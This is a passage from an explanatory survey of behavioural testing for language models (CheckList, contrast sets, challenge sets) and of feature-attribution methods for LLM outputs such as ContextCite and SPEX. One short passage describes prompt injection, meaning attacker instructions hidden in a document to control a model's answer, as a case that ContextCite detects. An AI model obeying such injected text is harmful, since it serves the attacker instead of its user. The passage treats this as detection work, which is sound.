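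The tester decides what the model should do before running it. This prevents a common mistake with explanations, where a person sees an output and then finds a reason it makes sense. It also allows a fair comparison of several models on the same suite. The choice of tests still isn't neutral, because a tester who has just seen a model fail on "can't say I" will probably write more tests like it.

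### Contrast sets

In April 2020, shortly before CheckList, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), a large group that included Singh, proposed another way to supplement held-out accuracy in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They ask the experts who created a dataset to edit real examples from its test set by hand, usually so that the correct label changes. In one negative film review, "gags are copious" became "gags are hilarious" and "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" became "it creates a deep connection". A model passes a contrast set only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. The share of sets it passes is its contrast consistency.

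The group did this for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. On film reviews, the language model BERT scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on 488 edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't inherently harder.

BERT's error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs it failed. If the 488 originals were typical of the test set, BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. Since there are only two labels, this means it gave both versions the same label in nearly all the failed pairs, even though the reviewer's verdict had reversed.

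Contrast sets keep the length and messiness of real texts, which CheckList's templates lose. They also test changes that a program can't make reliably. Gardner and colleagues point out that automatically editing a text so that its correct label changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. CheckList's DIR tests partly avoid this problem because they use cruder changes, such as adding an insult, and often specify only which way the prediction should move.

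A contrast set belongs to one dataset and needs an expert for every example, while a CheckList user can produce 200 cases from one line and use them on any sentiment model. An edited review may also differ from the original in several places, which makes a failure harder to trace. Gardner and colleagues reduce this problem by recommending that experts first list the relevant language phenomena and then label each edit accordingly, similar to how CheckList uses capabilities. They also don't let any model influence the edits, so that the test doesn't reflect one model's quirks.

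Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", because they can reveal that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. According to the CheckList talk, passing a test doesn't confirm that a model is right either.

### Earlier challenge datasets

Several of CheckList's principles are much older. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues describe a European project that ended in 1996 and produced about 5,000 test items each for English, French and German. The items covered ten core phenomena, including negation, and each tested a single phenomenon with a small vocabulary. They progressed from simple to complex, and many were deliberately ungrammatical, such as "He the boy saw". The project stored the items in a database for others to reuse and tried them on a commercial French grammar checker as a black box. The items mostly tested grammar,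 whereas CheckList tests what a model does with a sentence in a particular task.

Such collections then fell out of use for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass, in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), suggest that large-scale statistical evaluation may have displaced them, and describe how they returned as "challenge sets" for neural networks. Most of the new sets tested translation or inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and most were in English. Those written by hand typically had a few hundred examples. Before CheckList, a few researchers had filled templates from word lists, which gave them more control but made the sentences less natural.

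Ribeiro and colleagues contrast their easy cases with the difficult ones in many challenge sets. They cite *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) as an example. Naik and colleagues wanted to test systems "beyond normal operational capacity". They sorted the errors of one leading model into types, then wrote programs to produce more examples of the main types. One program added "and false is not true" to a sentence, because the model tended to predict a contradiction whenever "not" appeared.

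The contrast in difficulty is weaker than it sounds, since human annotators considered 98% of a sample of the arithmetic cases in these stress tests trivial for people. The tests differ more clearly in their origin. Naik and colleagues started from one model's mistakes, so their tests could miss weaknesses that model didn't have, while CheckList starts from a list of capabilities. The scoring also differs. Adding "and false is not true" is effectively an invariance test, but Naik and colleagues compared each output with the correct label. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the addition therefore fails their test but passes CheckList's.

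Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList as a complement to challenge sets and benchmarks. Its main advance over them is practical. It combines several existing kinds of test in one matrix, works for many tasks, and lets a developer write tests in an afternoon.

### What the method cannot address

CheckList detects problems that show up in a model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues list several other problems that it can't address directly: confusion between versions of a dataset, wrong labels, the habits of the people who wrote the training examples, worst-case security and lack of interpretability. Wrong labels in the training data might cause a test to fail, for example, but the failure wouldn't show that they were the cause. Security is hard to test this way because an attacker needs only one harmful input and will search for it, while a suite of ordinary sentences could easily miss it.

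Ribeiro and his coauthors cite their own LIME paper on the lack of interpretability. A failure rate of 82% on sentences with "can't say I" doesn't show whether the model ignores the phrase or gives too much weight to "love". They concede in the talk that a test may not lead to the source of a bug, but say developers have to find a bug before they can look for its cause. A developer could then run LIME on some of the failed sentences to see which words influenced the output, keeping in mind that LIME can mislead when words work as a pair.

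## What CheckList found and how far its evidence reaches

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on systems that already did well on benchmarks. They queried paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results when they did so again in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research language models further trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. On held-out sentences from SST-2, BERT was 92.7% accurate and RoBERTa 94.8%.

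### Five sentiment systems

The companies listed social media as a use for their services, so the tests were short sentences about airlines and altered versions of real tweets to airlines. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent, that Ribeiro and colleagues published.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence ("That is a private aircraft") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
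| Clear opinion ("I despised that aircraft") | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Tweet with an insult added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Tweet with a random link or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Tweet with a different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
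| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Distant negation ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great") | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

Google's service misclassified more than half of sentences like "The food is not poor", although either "positive" or "neutral" counted as correct. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three services failed at least 90% of the cases. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of them, so the technology of the time could handle such sentences.

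The two research models did better than the services on almost all tests except those that required the answer "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising because the companies regularly tested and improved their services with customer feedback, while BERT and RoBERTa had learned about sentiment only from film reviews.

About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation. BERT labeled 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, which would suggest that both models understand negation. BERT's failure rates of 84.8% and 74.0% in the last two rows contradict this. The reviews contained other clues to the sentiment that it could use. The contrast is weaker for RoBERTa, because two of its failure rates, 2.6% and 7.2%, are about what its benchmark score would suggest. It had serious trouble only when other words separated the negation from the opinion.

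The services passed a simple fairness check, always labeling sentences like "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT labeled them negative when the group named was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". Its training data included no neutral sentences, which may explain why it labeled these positive or negative, but not why the label depended on the group. Ribeiro and colleagues add that passing doesn't mean the services are fair, only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

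### Duplicate questions

The second task was to decide whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the benchmark, which is better than people do. But they failed some of CheckList's tests much more often than you would expect from those scores.

| Pair of questions | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / an accredited photographer? | Different | 78.4% | 78.0% |
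| How can I become more optimistic? / less pessimistic? | Duplicate | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / before 10pm? | Different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent? / after? | Different | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| How can I become a person who is not biased? / a biased person? | Different | 18.6% | 0.0% |

RoBERTa failed a third of the pairs about eating before or after a certain time, but none of those about life before or after taking a job. A developer who had written only one of these tests would have misjudged whether the model can tell "before" from "after".

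RoBERTa's results on questions about two people suggest that it relied on the order of the names. It classified every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different, along with 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", even though the questions in each pair mean the same thing. It also classified every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates, where the names stay in the same order but the meaning changes.

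A model that works this way should get "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" right, because the names switch places and the questions really are different. Yet the published failure rate is 100%, probably because of a mistake in the test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) reports that the released version of this test gave "duplicate" as the correct answer, apparently by accident. If the published figure came from that version, RoBERTa was right every time. Because a tester labels a template once for hundreds of cases, one labeling mistake can make a perfect result look like a complete failure.

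### Reading comprehension

For the third task, a larger version of BERT answered questions about short passages. Its benchmark score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 93.2 out of 100. It failed every case of the type "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." followed by the question "Who is not an actor?" It also failed every case that required matching "he" and "she" to a man's and a woman's name.

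One negation test revealed a stereotype. Ribeiro and colleagues used passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", varying the names and the job, and asked questions like "Who is a doctor?"

| Passage | Wrong answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The man is not a doctor, the woman is | The man | 89.1% |
| The woman is not a doctor, the man is | The woman | 3.2% |
| The man is not a secretary, the woman is | The man | 4.0% |
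| The woman is not a secretary, the man is | The woman | 60.5% |

If the tester had mixed the names at random, the failure rate for doctors would have been about 46%, and the model would have seemed to be guessing. In fact, it usually gave the answer that fit the stereotype, whatever the passage said. Most of these failures are therefore better evidence of gender bias than of trouble with negation, although the test is in the matrix's negation row.

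### Tests by Microsoft's team

Ribeiro, then at Microsoft Research, and his coauthors also wanted to know whether CheckList would help people who already tested their models carefully. They invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already used public benchmarks and had built its own for problems such as negation and emojis. Whenever the team or a customer found a bug, the team fixed it and added new examples to these benchmarks.

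The researchers explained the method without showing the tests they had written. The team thought of about 30 tests, and the researchers helped program about 20 of them. Many covered the same behaviors as the researchers' own tests, but some covered new ones, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team also proposed new capabilities, including handling sentiment that depends on what customers expect. For example, "There was no air conditioning" is a complaint only because passengers expect air conditioning.

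The team found many bugs it hadn't known about, planned to fix them in the next version, and said it would make CheckList part of its development process. This is the best evidence that the failures mattered in practice, because the team was responsible for a real product and had seen its customers' complaints. However, the paper doesn't report how many bugs the team found, and no comparison group spent five hours looking for bugs another way. Some of the benefit may have come from setting aside an afternoon for testing, with researchers there to write the code.

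### Eighteen practitioners

A second study did have a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on detecting duplicate questions. Six received only the instruction to explore different capabilities, six also received CheckList's list of capabilities with short descriptions, and six received the list and the template software. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

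| | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The paper's abstract summarizes this as almost three times as many bugs with CheckList. Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities, which added 3.3 bugs per person, while the software added only 0.7 more. That 0.7 could easily be chance, because each group had six people and the published margins were ±1.7 for the group with the list alone and ±0.9 for the group with both. The people without help tested mainly robustness, vocabulary and taxonomy, while the other two groups between them covered every capability.

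Templates made the tests about 40 times larger but didn't reveal many more bugs. However, Ribeiro and colleagues say that people without templates often missed bugs because their cases were too similar, even when they tested the right thing. Templates may also help more when a team reuses its tests for years.

The participants rated the severity of their own findings from 1 to 5. A test counted as a serious bug if they rated it 3 or higher, meaning the problem was worth investigating and fixing. People may overrate problems they discovered themselves, but someone who had written no tests rated the bugs again and got almost the same totals. The count may also include some bugs twice, because two tests can expose the same fault. Even so, the difference between 2.2 and 5.5 is large, and it supports the modest claim that a list of things to check helps people test a model they don't know.

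### How representative the failures are

Ribeiro and colleagues say that their sentiment table presents a subset of tests with high failure rates, so it can't show how often the systems failed overall. Luz de Araujo and Roth later ran BERT on all three released suites, which allows a rough check. Their scores imply that BERT's average failure rate was about 40% for sentiment, 37% for duplicate questions and 44% for reading comprehension. Its average in the published sentiment table is only 31%. Luz de Araujo and Roth didn't apply CheckList's tolerance of 0.1, which raises their figures, but BERT's failures clearly weren't limited to a few selected tests.

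The failures on neutral sentences are much less informative. BERT and RoBERTa were trained only on the labels "positive" and "negative", so their output counted as neutral only if the probability fell in the middle third, which is rare for such models. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's tests, BERT's average confidence in its sentiment predictions was 0.97. Its 94.6% failure rate on neutral sentences shows that a two-label model is unsuitable for tweets that may express no opinion, but it doesn't measure a language skill. The same goes for sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where BERT failed 98.4% of the cases and RoBERTa 95.4%. The two-label limit doesn't explain the services' failures, and Amazon's service failed 74.2% of those cases.

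High confidence can also make a test too easy. Some of CheckList's directional tests check that a change, such as adding "I used to think" before an opinion, does not make the model more confident. A model that is already 97% confident can hardly fail, because its confidence has little room to rise. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that these tests confuse the model's confidence with the strength of the sentiment in the text, since a model can be certain that a review is mildly positive.

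Another objection is that customers don't write like templates, and a test's failure rate doesn't show how often customers will run into the problem. Suppose one tweet in 500 puts its negation at the end of the sentence. A service that gets all of these tweets wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. If one tweet in 20 contains a place name, a much lower failure rate on those tweets could affect more customers.

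Ribeiro and colleagues reply that the tests cover basic skills these tasks require, and that the perturbation tests use naturally occurring text. This is a good answer for some of their results. Links and user names are common in tweets, so it matters that adding a random one changed a quarter of the Amazon service's predictions. The answer is less convincing for sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", which few passengers would write. To estimate the effect on customers, a company would have to count how often each pattern occurs in its own data.

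### Different testers, different failure rates

The failure rate also depends on who writes the templates. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, used CheckList on a Microsoft system that detects offensive content. Five people independently wrote sets of templates from the same written guidelines, and the same model had average failure rates of 38%, 20%, 28%, 26% and 34% on them. With only the second person's templates, the model would have seemed about twice as reliable as with only the first person's. Failure rates are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same tests.

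Even a good template can mislead testers about the cause of a failure, as the example of the doctors and secretaries shows. Ribeiro and Lundberg give another example in *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*. They built an email assistant on ChatGPT and tested whether it could politely decline 60 emails. It failed 53.3% of the time. The test was still useful, but most of the failures happened because the assistant wrote no reply at all, not because it was impolite.

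Ribeiro and Lundberg also criticize CheckList for assuming that developers already know how people will use their system, which they call "a terrible assumption". A list of language skills doesn't help a developer who hasn't realized that users will ask the email assistant for ideas on how to respond.

CheckList's software has practical limits too. It can choose between "a" and "an", but it can't make several parts of a sentence agree with one another, as languages with richer word endings require (*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, 2023). *AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that templates are complicated to design and that CheckList has difficulty capturing how capabilities interact. For example, a model might handle negation and changes over time separately but fail when a sentence combines them, as in "I no longer think the crew isn't friendly."

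### What models learn from the tests

A developer who finds a failure will want to add similar examples to the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in 2019 with machine-generated questions, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to questions written by people. CheckList's tests had the same problem.

Bhatt and colleagues retrained the offensive-content model five times, each time adding part of the data from a different person's templates. On new sentences from the same templates, the failure rate fell by about 29 percentage points on average, to between 0% and 4%. On sentences from the other four people's templates, it fell by about 8 points on average. The models had learned something general about offensive language, but most of the improvement was specific to the templates used in retraining.

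Overall scores on the ordinary benchmark hardly changed, which Bhatt and colleagues take as evidence that the model hadn't overfitted. This suggests the model still works on ordinary text, but it doesn't show how the model handles text that resembles the templates. The templates were meant to produce only offensive sentences, so a model could pass by learning to flag any sentence with a similar structure. Testing the model on harmless sentences built the same way would have shown whether it had learned to do this.

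Luz de Araujo and Roth studied the question more systematically by training BERT on the three original suites. In some experiments, they trained it on cases from every test and then tested it on new cases from the same tests. In others, they left out one test, or every test for one capability, and measured how well BERT did on what it hadn't seen. Their score is the harmonic mean of performance on ordinary held-out data and the average pass rate on the suite, so it is low if either is low. The table gives the scores for BERT trained on a mixture of suite cases and ordinary data.

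| Task | No training on the suite | New cases from the same tests | Test left out | Capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

BERT's score rose by about 20 points on every task when its training included cases from the same tests. When its training included no tests of the capability being measured, its score rose by only 1 point on duplicate questions and fell by 4 on reading comprehension. The gain on sentiment was larger, perhaps partly because the label "neutral" appears under several capabilities and was new to BERT.

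Training on similar tests can even do harm. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names reversed, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't. A model trained on only one of these patterns may learn to give the same answer whenever two questions differ only in the order of the names, and fail the other pattern completely.

The results were worse when the last stage of training used only the suite. BERT then passed nearly every new case in the sentiment suite, by the same kind of calculation as before, but its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.7% to 82.3%. In reading comprehension, the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of these models responded to real passages with the first word, a full stop or nothing, which is enough to pass an invariance test. The same models got almost perfect scores on the minimum functionality tests,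 so they had learned to treat the templates differently from ordinary text.

A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests learned a similar shortcut. It labeled 95% of film reviews negative (about 47% were) but almost none of the template sentences (about 43% were).

Luz de Araujo and Roth don't recommend training on behavioral tests with the methods available in 2023, though mixing in ordinary data prevented most of the damage. The original CheckList suites have been public since 2020, so a company may have unknowingly trained a model on them, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of the model's skill.

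### Newer models

A second study, *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), ran the original suites on models that follow written instructions, including Google's open model Flan-T5-XL and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The scores below combine ordinary performance and suite performance, as before. The BERT figures come from the earlier study, so the comparison is approximate.

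| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.8 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| ChatGPT | 93.1 | 74.8 | 14.4 |
| ChatGPT, with worked examples in the prompt | 91.3 | 77.3 | 64.2 |

ChatGPT's low score on reading comprehension probably has more to do with the scoring than with its ability to read. Ordinary answers had to match the expected words exactly, so "The answer is Amanda" would be wrong if the key said "Amanda". Adding examples of the expected format raised the score by 50 points. On sentiment, ChatGPT's combined score of 93.1 means it passed at least 87% of the suite on average, compared with about 60% for BERT.

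The study also added instructions to the prompt that explained what each test expected, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". The instructions helped most with conventions, such as when to answer "neutral" and whether to ignore an irrelevant introduction to a question. They did the most harm on tests of negation, antonyms and pronouns. This suggests that some CheckList failures happen because the prompt doesn't explain how to do the task, and adding a sentence may fix them. Other failures come from a weakness in handling language, which a longer prompt can make worse.

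The March 2023 version of ChatGPT appears to be the newest model with published results on the original suites. It already passed most of the sentiment suite, so that suite would probably reveal little about the best models of late 2026. The other two suites are harder to judge, because ChatGPT did no better than BERT at detecting duplicate questions when it was given no examples, and the scoring obscured its results on reading comprehension.

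Researchers have continued to test negation in other ways. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes 2023 work by Truong and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and that larger models ignored it more. Only training to follow instructions reduced the problem.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on original and negated versions of questions about facts, logic and images. When a question was negated, the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The test resembles CheckList's "Who is not an actor?" test, which BERT failed every time, but its questions are harder, so a model could fail them and still classify the sentiment of "The food is not poor" correctly.

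## Feature attribution applied to large language models

LIME explains a numerical output, such as the probability that a review is positive. A large language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token, usually with some randomness. To find out which parts of a prompt led to an answer, a researcher must first decide which part of the answer to explain and how to turn it into a number.

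### From an answer to a number

Suppose a user gives a model an article about a bridge and asks when the bridge opened. The model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932. That was three years late." A single token, such as "1932", is the easiest thing to explain, because choosing the next token is a classification with a very long list of labels. But explaining every token this way would produce a dozen lists of scores for two short sentences.

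To explain a sentence or a whole answer, researchers usually delete part of the prompt and compute how probable the same words would be after the shortened prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as well-established practice. Each shortened prompt takes one pass through the model, and there is no sampling noise because the model doesn't write anything new.

However, this number depends on the exact wording of the answer. With a sentence removed, the model might become more likely to answer "It opened in 1932, after a three-year delay." The original wording would then be less probable, so the missing sentence would get a high score even though the answer means the same thing. Comparing the meanings of the old and new answers avoids this problem, but it requires the model to generate new answers, which reintroduces randomness.

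A service that returns only text doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the user would have to request many answers to each shortened prompt and count how many still give 1932. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points can take about 100 answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces also don't provide the gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input) or attention weights that other methods need. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says that Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

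### ContextCite: LIME with sentences

The closest descendant of LIME for text generators is ContextCite. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find which sentences of a supplied document caused a model to write a particular statement. Their program deletes random sets of sentences, computes the probability of the original statement each time, and fits a weighted sum:

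log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its score, b is the intercept and d is the number of sentences. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are easier to fit than probabilities because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

| | LIME for text | ContextCite |
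|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Words | Usually sentences |
| Number explained | Probability of a label | Log-odds of the original statement |
| Altered copies | 5,000 by default | 32 to 256 |
| Weight of each copy | Higher if closer to the original | Equal |
| Sparse fit | Lasso picks the words, then a second fit | Lasso alone |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME extended to generated text, with all copies weighted equally. Equal weighting removes the need to choose a kernel width, but each score then measures a sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, rather than its effect in the full document.

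In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 shortened versions of the text to find that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a weighted sum described the model well. So few versions are enough because most sentences don't affect the answer. In theory, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the model relies on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

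The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news stories. One measure was how much a statement's probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than SHAP's sampling method, especially with few copies.

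Both measures rely on deleting sentences, the same operation that produced the scores. They are good evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting sentences, but they don't test whether the scores predict the model's answer when the question is reworded or the document is new.

### Using the scores to find errors

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried three practical uses. First, they gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sentences for one of its own answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this check separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing the model the whole context again. Second, they had the model answer again from the highest-scoring sentences alone, and its answers improved. This can help when irrelevant text distracted the model, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

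The third use was finding prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This result is the most convincing of the three because the correct explanation was known in advance, as it was when Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had built themselves. It is also a favorable case, since a successful injection strongly affects the response and sits in one place.

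Repetition is harder to handle. Suppose a document states the same fact in five sentences, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting one sentence then matters only if the other four are also missing. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so the other four are all missing in about one copy out of 16, and each sentence gets about a sixteenth of the score it would have had if it were the only one stating the fact. A user who sees five low scores may conclude that the model answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say the method is likely to fail on repeated information, and suggest checking the fit on copies that the program didn't use for fitting, much as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME.

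A sentence can also correctly get a low score even though it supports the answer, if the model had already learned the fact in training. ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, while an ordinary citation points to sentences that support it. This difference is useful when a model misreads a sentence, because ContextCite can find that sentence even though it doesn't support the claim.

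Feature attribution can also miss parts of the prompt that influence an answer through the model's own earlier words. If a document gives a person's birth year, the model may write, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the birth year from the document may barely affect the second sentence, because the model can still work out the age from the first. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence through the earlier parts of an answer back to the prompt.

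Deleting whole sentences produces fewer ungrammatical fragments than deleting words, but it can still change the meaning of what remains. Another example in the ContextCite paper is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Some methods compared in the attribution-graph paper replace text instead of deleting it. One inserts end-of-text markers, and another, ReaGent, inserts words predicted by RoBERTa, the same model that suggests words for CheckList's templates. Predicted words look more natural but add new content.

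A model can also learn to produce such citations directly. *SelfCite* (2025) compares methods on a citation benchmark with five kinds of task. ContextCite, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, averaged 64.3 out of 100 with 32 calls and 68.9 with 256. GPT-4o averaged 65.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 67.2. A model fine-tuned on ContextCite's output averaged 65.7, keeping much of the quality without the repeated calls. However, this model generates its citations as text, so they may not match what influenced a particular answer.

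### Words that work together

ContextCite can also score single words, but its scores then predict the effects of deletions less accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. The same problem arose with "not bad", and Kang and colleagues give another example, "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Deleting "never" turns the model's prediction negative.

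Their method, SPEX, gives scores to groups of words as well as single words. It uses a Fourier transform, which splits the model's output into one term for every possible group:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over every group of words T

S is the set of words present, f(S) is the model's output, and F(T) is the coefficient of group T. A term's sign flips once for every word of T that is present. The earlier classifier, in which only "not" and "bad" matter, gave probabilities of 0.9 with both words, 0.3 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.4 with neither. Its coefficients are:

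| Group | F |
|---|---|
| No words | 0.425 |
| "not" | −0.175 |
| "bad" | −0.075 |
| "not" and "bad" | +0.225 |

With both words present, the terms are 0.425 + 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.9, exactly the classifier's output. The first three add up to 0.675, the value the best weighted sum gave. The fourth, 0.225, is the amount by which that sum fell short, and it is larger than the term for either word alone.

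A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible groups of words, too many to measure unless the text is short. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter, and that these are small. To choose which words to hide, it uses an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It then identifies the important groups from the changes in the model's output, without searching through them all. Earlier methods of this kind could handle about 20 words or sentences, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. For long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word or sentence separately.

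Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed in *ProxySPEX* that if a group of three words matters, some of the pairs and single words in it usually matter too. Their program uses this pattern to query the model less often. It fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important groups from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same faithfulness, and was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse weighted sum.

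These explanations are better approximations, but they are harder to read. In two of the tests, ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep its full faithfulness. A list of 200 groups is no easier to understand than the long lists of weights that Ribeiro and colleagues had ruled out. A developer could look at only the largest few, but the explanation would then be somewhat less accurate.

### How many queries a long prompt needs

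The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the pieces. The estimates below are for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, made up of 100 sentences of 20 tokens each. They assume that the service returns the probability of the original answer, that each query takes one pass, and that each pass processes all 2,000 tokens. Deleting text would shorten the passes, and the answer would lengthen them slightly. For ProxySPEX, the range is 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* queries for *n* pieces, as in its experiments.

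| Method | Pieces | Queries | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 100 sentences | 32 to 256 | 0.06 to 0.5 million |
| Delete one sentence at a time | 100 sentences | 100 | 0.2 million |
| ProxySPEX | 100 sentences | 1,300 to 5,300 | 3 to 11 million |
| SPEX | 100 sentences | 20,000 | 40 million |
| Delete one token at a time | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4 million |
| LIME with default settings | 2,000 tokens | 5,000 | 10 million |
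| ProxySPEX | 2,000 tokens | 44,000 to 175,000 | 88 to 350 million |
| Delete every pair of tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2 million | 4 billion |

A developer who wants to understand one strange answer can easily run 32 queries, which can run at the same time and be reused for every statement in the answer. Explaining every answer this way would multiply a service's running costs by about 32. Finding interactions among 2,000 separate tokens takes too much computation for routine use. If the service returns only text and the user requests 100 answers per shortened prompt, even ContextCite's approach needs 3,200 to 25,600 answers.

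The computation these methods require probably helps explain why researchers have tested them mostly on small models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested its method on eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts and one response per prompt from each model.

| Method | Texts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Wikipedia questions, multi-document questions, news summaries | Phi-3-mini, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) |
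| SPEX | Film reviews, multi-document questions, questions requiring counting or arithmetic | DistilBERT, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
| ProxySPEX | The same three kinds, plus captioned images | DistilBERT, two 8-billion Llama models, CLIP |
| Probabilistic attribution | Seven prompts | Eight models of up to 1.7 billion |

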